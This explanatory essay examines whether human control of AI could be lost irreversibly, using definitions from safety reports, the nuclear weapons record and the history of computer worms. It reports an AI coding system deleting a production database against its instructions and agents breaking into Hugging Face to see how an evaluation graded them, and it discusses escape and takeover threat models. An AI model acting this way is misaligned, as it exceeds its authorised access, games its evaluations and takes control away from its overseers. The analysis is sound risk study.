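# Can Human Control over Technology Be Lost Irreversibly, and Does Intelligence Have Limits?

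## What "control", "irreversible loss" and "intelligence" mean

Loss of control of a technology means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Engineers have long used the phrase for skidding cars and for aircraft that leave their flight path. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it usually refers to the larger possibility that AI systems will act in ways that neither their developers nor anyone else can stop. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing, as the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes. The report is an assessment of the evidence, and advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on it.

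Experts disagree about how likely such a loss is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the abilities they would need, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the disagreement concerns three questions. Does the record of human control over earlier technologies apply to AI? If people lose control of an AI system, can they regain it? Does intelligence have a limit near the human level, so that no machine could greatly outdo people?

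### The arguments in premises

On past technologies, the confident argument is an induction:

1. People have kept control of every powerful technology so far.
2. AI resembles those technologies in whatever made control possible.
3. Therefore people will probably keep control of AI.

The worried argument denies the resemblance. Earlier machines did not make decisions across the whole range of human affairs, and AI systems may. The researcher Katja Grace sets out the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). In outline:

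1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will also often be able to take decisions that nobody gave them, because better decision-making will let them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.

Grace adds that a future outside human control would be bad by human values. She also notes the main objection, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" to carry out their will.

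On regaining control, the confident argument starts from the physical needs of computers:

1. AI systems depend on data centres, networks and electricity.
2. People can shut these down, if necessary at great cost.
3. An AI system without them cannot go on acting.
4. Therefore people can regain control after losing it.

A worried argument can take its first three premises from AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, and needs a fourth about permanence:

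1. Advances in AI may make events move much faster, in technology and in society.
2. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. Some of what happens in that time will be permanent.
5. Therefore people may lose control and have no means of regaining it.

Grace compares this to the stopping distance of a car, which includes the distance the car covers while the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them. But she notes that AI would probably also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a similar warning in 1960. He wrote that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people cannot step in before it is complete,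 they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Both conditions matter, because people can still correct a fast action afterwards if it is reversible.

The arguments about intelligence turn on the idea of a *ceiling*, the best performance that any agent, however intelligent, could reach on a given task or measure. The distance between the best human performance and the ceiling is the *headroom*. The confident argument says that there is little of it:

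1. Every task has a ceiling.
2. On the tasks that matter most for power over the world, the best people are already close to it.
3. Therefore even the most intelligent machine would have only a small advantage over people.

The worried argument says that there is a great deal:

1. On those same tasks, the headroom is large.
2. AI development will continue long enough to use much of it.
3. A system with a large advantage on those tasks could take control from people and prevent them from regaining it.
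4. Therefore people may permanently lose control to a machine more intelligent than they are.

### Telling a definitional premise from an empirical one

Some of these premises are *empirical*, meaning that observation or experiment could show them to be false. Others are *definitional*, meaning that they are true because of what their words or axioms mean, so no observation could refute them. The wording of a premise doesn't always show which kind it is.

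Suppose a traveller complains that airlines never return lost luggage. If "lost" means that a suitcase failed to appear at the carousel, the claim is empirical, and one suitcase delivered two days later refutes it. But nothing can refute the claim if "lost" means that the owner never sees the suitcase again, because the traveller will say that the delivered suitcase was only late. So the test is to describe an observation that ought to count against the premise and see whether its defender accepts the counterexample or gives it another name.

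A traveller who dismisses every counterexample as "late" learns nothing about airlines. But the airline's records can still show how many suitcases never come back. Under the strict definition, the empirical question becomes how often real losses occur, rather than whether owners recover their luggage.

Of the premises above, "every task has a ceiling" is close to true by definition, since there must be a best performance that any agent could reach, or at least a limit that none could pass. The claim that people are already near the ceiling on important tasks is empirical. Whether some other premises are definitional or empirical depends on how one word is defined, and for most of them that word is "control".

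### Must a loss of control be hard to reverse?

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer or a network. If an agent began copying a company's files to an outside server and engineers switched it off within the hour, they would not have lost control in the 2025 sense, because they had a clear path to regaining it. The definition excludes every quick recovery for the same reason. Whether people can regain lost control is then largely a matter of wording, and the empirical question becomes whether events with no clear way back occur at all.

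The wording leaves some cases unsettled, because a path can exist without being clear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss a fictional scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. Nobody can see a clear path back at first, but people eventually pull the systems offline and slowly recover.

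In the 2026 edition of the report, Bengio and colleagues drop the word "clear" and describe scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This wording is less vague about what people know at the time, but it combines two very different situations. An *irreversible loss* is one that no available action could undo. A loss that is extremely costly to undo is still reversible, so showing that recovery would be ruinous is not evidence that it would be impossible.

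Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 definition but separates cases where regaining control is costly from those where it is impossible, because they call for different preparations. People need a response plan for the costly cases, but only work done beforehand can help with the impossible ones. He also argues that such work can move a scenario from impossible to costly, for example by giving people a physical means of rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure. If he is right, whether a loss of control is irreversible depends on which actions are available, and therefore on what people have built before it begins.

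How bad a loss of control is and whether people can reverse it are separate questions. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". A harmless program that nobody could ever delete would be an irreversible but trivial loss. Even in grave cases, according to Gruetzemacher, a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction and might instead leave humanity alive but without influence.

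The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI) defines the risk differently, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's definition doesn't address whether control can be regained. The Code does mention risks that are "difficult or impossible to reverse", but it treats this as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk, not an essential one. Under this definition, the engineers who switched off their agent within the hour lost control and regained it. Whether people can regain control is then a wholly empirical question, and in some cases they already have.

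Safety engineers also define loss of control without reference to whether it can be reversed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries in which control is lost whenever a system operates outside its safety limits. This can happen even when every component works as designed.

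Losses of control also differ in who brings them about. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates a distinction between active loss, in which AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions because of competition or strong trust in the systems. Bengio and colleagues deal mainly with active loss. The distinction matters for recovery because a passive loss may involve no opponent. The obstacle is then people's own dependence on the system, and switching it off may be technically easy but socially very hard.

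### Apollo's scale of severity and persistence

Older writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, with a sufficiently capable system either remaining under human control or not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a shift towards treating it as a matter of degree. A policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the term "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, it covers even a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails.

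Stix and colleagues offer the most developed scale. One axis is *severity*, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly. The other is *persistence*, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm. They divide the scale into three ranges:

- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can easily contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
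- *Strict loss of control* covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Persistence in this sense is narrower than irreversibility. It covers only whether people can stop further harm, not whether they can repair the harm already done. A flood that engineers stop on its second day has low persistence even if the town it flooded never recovers.

To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight fell into the bounded range, and the other four, all extinction scenarios, fell into the strict one. None fell below about $1.4 billion, a threshold the researchers adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. They conclude that deviations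 should not count as loss of control.

That conclusion is about what writers have in mind when they speak of losing control. The scenarios are imagined, so counting them does not show how often each kind of event would happen. Stix and colleagues also had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes of the plot. The 12 scenarios therefore cannot show whether severity and persistence ever differ. The scale is still useful for sorting cases if one assesses severity and persistence separately.

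### Control as setting and achieving goals

All these definitions describe what happens when control fails. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that few writers on the subject first explain what control is. They propose defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them.

Two conditions narrow this definition. The goal must not be certain to happen anyway, so someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow does not control the sunrise. Success must also be reliable, so someone who wins the lottery without cheating does not control the draw. Chin and colleagues also list what control requires in practice: the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening; a range of responses wide enough for the disturbances that arise (the "law of requisite variety"); and sufficient agreement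 among the goals of the system's different parts.

Control in this sense is always relative to who has it and at what level. When a road closes, a delivery company may lose control of one truck's schedule but keep control of its business by sending the goods another way. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system has taken it over.

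This definition is broad enough to include ordinary failures. Chin and colleagues let context determine what "plausibly" and "reliably" mean, and one of their examples is an airline chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. They accept this and write that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed "for a long time".

### Have people always kept control?

Applying each definition to the same three events shows the effect of its wording. The first is a real event from 2025, when an AI coding system deleted a company's production database although its instructions forbade any changes. The second is the fictional lock-out of hospitals and ports described above, and the third is extinction, which is hypothetical.

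| Definition | Deleted database | Lock-out with slow recovery | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes, if recovery is costly enough | Yes |
| Strict loss, Stix and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for the database's owner | Yes, for the operators | Yes, for everyone |

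Under the broad definitions, the claim that people have always kept control of their technologies is false. The deleted database is a counterexample, as is any car that has skidded off a road. The operators of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant lost control of a reactor in 1986. A confident argument that starts from an unbroken record of control therefore needs a stricter definition of "control".

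In the strictest sense the claim is true, but it could hardly have been otherwise, because if an earlier technology had caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it. Every generation will find no extinction in its past, whether its ancestors were safe or lucky. The absence of past extinctions is therefore very weak evidence about the danger of the next technology. Near misses are better evidence because people survive to record them. A permanent loss that people survived would also be better evidence.

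Earlier technologies are therefore most informative about the cases in between, which are serious losses and recoveries that were slow, expensive or incomplete. Chin and colleagues also mention writers who reject the premise because they hold that people never controlled technology, and so have no control to lose. By the suitcase test, this claim too is partly a choice of words, because it depends on how complete an influence must be to count as control.

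### Intelligence, ceilings and plateaus

In these arguments, intelligence means success at achieving goals across many different tasks. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised a formal measure of intelligence in this sense. The definition considers only results, so a system can be intelligent whether or not it is conscious or reasons as people do. A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

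Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. If intelligence is success at achieving goals, then "a more intelligent agent will be better at getting its way" is nearly true by definition and tells us little about machines. The empirical content of the argument for worrying about loss of control is in three conditions that Bengio and colleagues list for the scenarios they discuss, none of which follows from the meaning of "intelligent": AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them in that way, and people must deploy them where the systems have or can gain the opportunity to do so.

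Whether intelligence has a limit is a harder question than it looks, because people use "limit" for several things.

A ceiling on a task is a limit set by the task itself. In noughts and crosses, a careful player can always force at least a draw, so no amount of intelligence will let an opponent win. A ceiling on a measure is a limit set by the way performance is scored. A ten-year-old and a professor of mathematics may both get full marks on a multiplication test, but only because it has no questions hard enough to separate them. A plateau in progress is a period in which performance stops improving, for whatever reason. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress would slow or plateau before 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, and equally plausible that it would continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A plateau caused by such shortages would not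 mean that better performance on the tasks was impossible.

There are practical ways to tell these apart. If two candidates who scored the same on one test score differently on a harder one, the ceiling was in the measure. If performance starts rising again with a new method or more resources, the halt was a plateau. Establishing a ceiling on a task requires an argument from the rules of a game, from mathematics or from physics that no agent could do better, since a halt alone could be a plateau.

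The confident argument holds only if performance on tasks has ceilings close to the human level. Neither a benchmark on which every leading model scores full marks nor a year of disappointing progress would show that such ceilings exist. The worried argument is also incomplete, because a rising score on one measure shows room for improvement on that measure, not on every task relevant to human control.

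People could lose control even if superintelligence is impossible. In the strict sense, a superintelligent system far exceeds people in "virtually all" domains, and no system can do that if people are already near the ceiling in many of them. A system could still greatly outdo people at the few tasks on which their control depends, such as breaking into computers or persuading officials. Under Chin and colleagues' definition of loss of control, people can lose control even to systems far weaker than that.

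## Nuclear weapons and the argument from past control

Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence for the premise that people have kept control of every powerful technology so far. In the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 of them. Some have fallen out of aircraft, and warning systems have reported nonexistent attacks more than once. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and no false alarm has started a nuclear war. How relevant this record is to AI depends on what produced it.

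### How control of nuclear weapons works

The most basic barrier to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material, because even someone with complete blueprints needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and weapon designers usually want about 90%. Raising the share takes an industrial plant, often with thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to process the spent fuel.

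Other barriers keep finished weapons from going off without an order. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons in Europe with *permissive action links*, locks that prevent arming until someone enters a code. Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. Officers down the chain of command check that the order is genuine, and nobody can carry it out alone.

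Safety competes with readiness, because commanders want weapons that always work when ordered and never go off without an order. In 1959, experts at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

Control between states depends on treaties and inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts material from civilian plants. The treaty has only partly worked. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The clean record on accidental explosions and accidental war therefore does not extend to the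 spread of the weapons.

### Goldsboro and the false alarms

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. A single switch prevented an explosion 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

The National Security Archive explains that the two bombs failed to explode for different reasons. The break-up pulled the safety pins out of the first bomb. Its parachute opened and much of the arming sequence ran, but its arming switch stayed on "safe". The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so a timer never started its high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts it needed to detonate.

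According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, later wrote that three of the four safety devices on one bomb had failed. The Air Force kept flying armed bombers around the clock for another seven years and stopped only after further crashes in Spain and Greenland.

The false alarms were failures of information. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software simulating an attack had passed from a test into the live display, and that nobody could reproduce the fault exactly. Early reports had wrongly blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Other sensors, when checked, showed no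 launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists says this check came six minutes after the alarm, but according to a document from the National Security Archive, NORAD still concluded at eight minutes that an attack was under way.

The following June, a faulty 46-cent chip changed zeros to twos in routine messages, which then showed 2 missiles and later 200. Bomber crews started their engines before commanders saw that the sensors showed nothing unusual. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Jimmy Carter that another malfunction might cause a false alert, but assured him that because people read the data, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

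The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced a similar decision shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. He was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow during a period of high tension (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). His satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for launches and reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar also showed nothing. If he had reported the alarm as real, war would not necessarily have followed, because Soviet forces were organised mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards.

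### Perrow, Sagan and the high-reliability theorists

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The systems are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, there is time to rearrange classes. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow saw no good way to organise such a plant, because operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires strict central rules.

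Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These do dangerous work every day with very few accidents. The researchers credited backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and giving front-line staff the authority to act.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls in the archives and thought that Perrow's theory explained them better, although the absence of any accidental war seemed to favour the Berkeley group. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin,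 faulty wiring made the alarm give the signal for take-off instead. Pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors were about to take off when a car from the command centre stopped them.

Sagan also doubted that backups and experience help as much as the Berkeley group believed. An extra sensor is another source of false alarms, and people may take less care when they expect a backup to catch their mistakes. Organisations learn slowly when they have reasons to hide errors. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that officials blamed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than on the design of the system. He thought the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

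Both sides can cite a near miss, either as a success for the safeguards or as luck. A fair test is whether whatever prevented disaster was there for that purpose. In 1979 and 1980 it was, because commanders had independent sensors to check the computers against. Goldsboro is more worrying. The switch on the first bomb worked, but the impact turned the same type of switch on the second bomb to "armed", and some of the damage that kept that bomb from exploding was accidental.

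### What a clean record can prove

In the late 1960s, American officials set a standard that the risk of an accidental detonation anywhere in the nuclear arsenal should be no more than one in a million per year. A review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could estimate the probability for some accident conditions. Because no accidental detonation had occurred, senior officials decided they could order more studies and improve the weapons gradually. The National Security Archive reports that experts at Sandia found this disturbing.

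The officials were relying on an argument from past control, and some arithmetic shows how little such an argument can support. Suppose that each year carries the same independent chance *p* of an accidental nuclear war. The probability of 80 years without one is then (1 − *p*)^80. To find the highest yearly chance compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^80 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%.

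If the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war were 3.7%, there would be one chance in 20 of a record as good as ours, and a 95% chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years. The probability of a clean record would be about 45% with a yearly chance of 1%, and about 92% with 0.1%. A clean record is therefore only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Showing from a clean record alone that the yearly risk is as low as one in a million would take about three million years without an accidental war.

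The 3.7% is an upper limit, so the true figure may be far lower, and knowing how the safeguards work could justify believing that it is. The chance has surely also varied from year to year with the number of weapons and relations between the nuclear powers.

False alarms provide more evidence because each one tests the people who must catch it. The 1979 alarm, three in 1980 and Petrov's were five tests without a failure. By the same arithmetic, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% per alarm, and a hundred successes would lower the limit to about 3%. There were probably many more than five alarms. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence". But a hundred alarms on quiet days would be weak evidence of how people handle one during a crisis.

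As with past extinctions, a clean record is also subject to a selection effect, and a short calculation shows how much it matters. Let *W* be the probability of an accidental nuclear war over the whole period, and *E* the probability that such a war would kill everyone. There are survivors with probability 1 − *WE*, and no war at all with probability 1 − *W*. Given that there are survivors, the probability that they find a clean record is

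(1 − *W*) / (1 − *WE*).

Suppose *W* is 95%. If every war leaves survivors, observers find a record without nuclear war only 5% of the time. If half of such wars kill everyone, the figure rises to about 10%. If all of them do, it is 100%, as it would be for any other *W* below certainty, so the record provides no evidence about the danger. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so this effect weakens the evidence from the nuclear record only a little. It would apply in full to a loss of control that killed everyone.

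Some philosophers reject this reasoning. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a large firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, human survival may be evidence that the danger was small. Defenders of the selection effect reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas most people alive today would never have been born if humanity had gone extinct earlier. Even if Leslie's comparison holds, it only justifies returning to the earlier calculation, in which 80 years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly chance of 3.7%.

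### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six complete bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. Technicians took them apart, and in 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993, and international inspectors found no sign that any remained.

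The technicians also destroyed the blueprints, but they kept what they had learned. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that building a bomb takes practical skills that no document fully records, so a country that stops practising may partly lose them. Later generations would still know that a bomb is possible and roughly how it works. South Africa's disarmament therefore lasts because any new programme would need enriched uranium, which is scarce, and inspectors watch the country's stock.

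Disarmament was also easy in one respect: one government held all the bombs, and it wanted to be rid of them.

### The case that control carries over to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case that people can control AI much as they control other technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that capability need not turn into power, because people decide what a system may do. Approving every action would be slow, but people can use other controls, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and rules that give a program only the access it needs. Where a task requires superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

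Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly. If a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before giving it more important work. They add that people using AI tools will roughly keep up with AI alone in areas such as political forecasting and persuasion.

They compare AI accidents to accidents in nuclear power rather than to nuclear weapons. An accident at a power plant does most of its harm locally, which gives each country a reason to regulate its own plants, and nuclear power had no equivalent of the arms race. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They acknowledge assuming that AI is similar enough to past technologies for familiar patterns to hold, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They also reject numerical estimates of AI risk because there is no useful class of similar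 past events to count. The same objection applies to inferring a low AI risk from the nuclear record.

In 2026, AI agents undergoing tests broke into outside systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, given enough investment, because known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident. They add that the misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm.

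This is close to Sagan's complaint that organisations in the nuclear command had methods of control but failed to use them. The question becomes whether companies actually do what engineers could do, and other industries have a mixed record on that.

The pair have also qualified their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) writes that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. By November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) was calling for resilience, the capacity to limit and absorb harm, to become central. It treats alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as only one defence among many. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment. The disagreement is largely about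 whether audits and access rules would still work against a capable system trying to get round them.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, is more dismissive of the danger. In an essay for the Internet Governance Project, he argues that people decide which tasks AI performs, and that machines have an off switch and only the values people give them. He also argues that political institutions and treaties have managed nuclear weapons, which he considers far more dangerous than AI. He compares an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people to a runaway train, and holds the people who built and deployed it responsible.

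Part of this argument depends on how it defines a human mistake. If every harmful act by a machine counts as one, no machine behaviour could show that people had lost control. But a person can be responsible for a train without being able to stop it. Choosing a machine's tasks also does not guarantee control over what follows. Soviet leaders chose to build Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could pass launch orders to missiles if nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership was lost. This left fewer people able to catch an error like the one Petrov caught.

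Mueller also makes the empirical claim that a real threat would come from something that could reproduce and preserve itself against human will, and that machines are not like this.

### Where an AI agent differs from a bomb

The case against applying the nuclear record to AI is that AI systems may plan, copy themselves and act on goals, which a bomb does not do. There is already evidence for some of this. The designers of nuclear safeguards had to worry about accidents and other people, but never about the weapon trying to get past its own locks.

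AI agents have already been observed planning. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that in the most prominent incident of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. But it is still an assumption that agents could outplan people who knew about them and were working to stop them, and the agents in the 2026 incidents were bad at hiding their traces.

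Anyone who has an AI model's files can already duplicate them. The copy is a working model, whereas a nuclear blueprint is harmless on its own, although running a large model still takes powerful computers. The worried argument often depends on a stronger claim, that an agent could copy itself without permission and keep the copies running while people tried to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor class this kind of escape under catastrophic misalignment, which they call a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle the question.

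AI systems have also acted on goals, if that means choosing steps that lead to a result. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did this, choosing steps their developers had not intended. Whether they have values in Mueller's sense makes no difference to someone whose system they enter. The incident does not establish the much stronger claim that an AI system would keep a goal of its own for months, across many different tasks, and resist people who tried to change it.

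AI is also harder to inspect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the computers inside are doing.

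## Computer worms, smallpox and the recall of things that copy themselves

Unlike nuclear weapons, computer worms and biological viruses such as smallpox copy themselves, and people have made large efforts to eradicate them. Those efforts are the nearest precedent for recalling an AI model once copies of it have spread.

### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer over a network without help from users. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and research centres. The first reports came at 9 p.m. By early morning the worm had infected thousands of machines, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The worm copied itself so often that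 it clogged the machines, though it deleted nothing.

Nobody knows exactly how many computers it reached. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected, which someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

Morris lost control of the program within hours. According to the court that upheld his conviction in 1991, it multiplied much faster than he had expected, so he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Many sites disconnected their computers, which protected them but also kept them from receiving fixes. University experts worked out how to stop the worm, and a group at Berkeley had posted fixes by late the next night. Spafford's *The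 Internet Worm Incident* describes many days of disruption, but most sites had removed the worm within two days.

GAO found no lasting damage beyond lost computing and staff time, which the Harvard researcher valued at between $100,000 and $10 million. Experts said the worm could have erased files with a few changes. The defenders deserve credit for the quick recovery, but the worm did no lasting damage because Morris had not included destructive code.

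### Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread among computers running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited in October 2008, but about a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). Estimates of the peak number of infected machines range from 5 million to 15 million.

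Security experts worried most about what the unknown author might do with so many computers. Every day the infected machines checked a new list of internet addresses for instructions. Researchers worked out how the program generated the list, so defenders could register or block the addresses before the author used them. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, and the group had less than three weeks to get more than 100 countries to cooperate.

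The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that the effort against the Conficker worm had largely kept its author from using the infected machines. However, the author managed to update nearly a million computers, and in April 2009 some infected machines began advertising fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought.

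The group thought its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 million and 13 million machines still carried it. Asghari and colleagues studied almost six years of records and found that nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

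In many countries the infections disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows they depended on, so owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than other people to replace their computers. National clean-up campaigns had no visible effect on how quickly infections declined. Two North American internet providers said some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Finland, which had been notifying owners since 2005, kept its infection rate low throughout.

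Some machines are also hard to repair. Vijayan's *Conficker* mentions older systems that their owners cannot patch, such as those an outside company maintains. Dragos' *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026) reports that Conficker is still spreading in industrial networks that have never been cleaned. Dragos sells help with such clean-ups, but its report fits the slow decline that Asghari and colleagues measured.

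### How many hosts need protection

To stop something from spreading, people do not have to protect every host. Let *R* be the average number of others that one infected host infects when nobody has protection. If people protect a share *v* of all hosts, that share of the infections fails, and each infected host infects only *R*(1 − *v*) others. The number of new cases falls from one round of infection to the next if

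*R*(1 − *v*) < 1, which means *v* > 1 − 1/*R*.

With *R* = 5 the threshold is 80%. Small differences on either side of it soon become large ones, as a simple calculation shows for an outbreak that starts with 1,000 cases:

| Share protected (*R* = 5) | New infections per case | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.5 | about 58,000 |
| 80% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.5 | about 1 |

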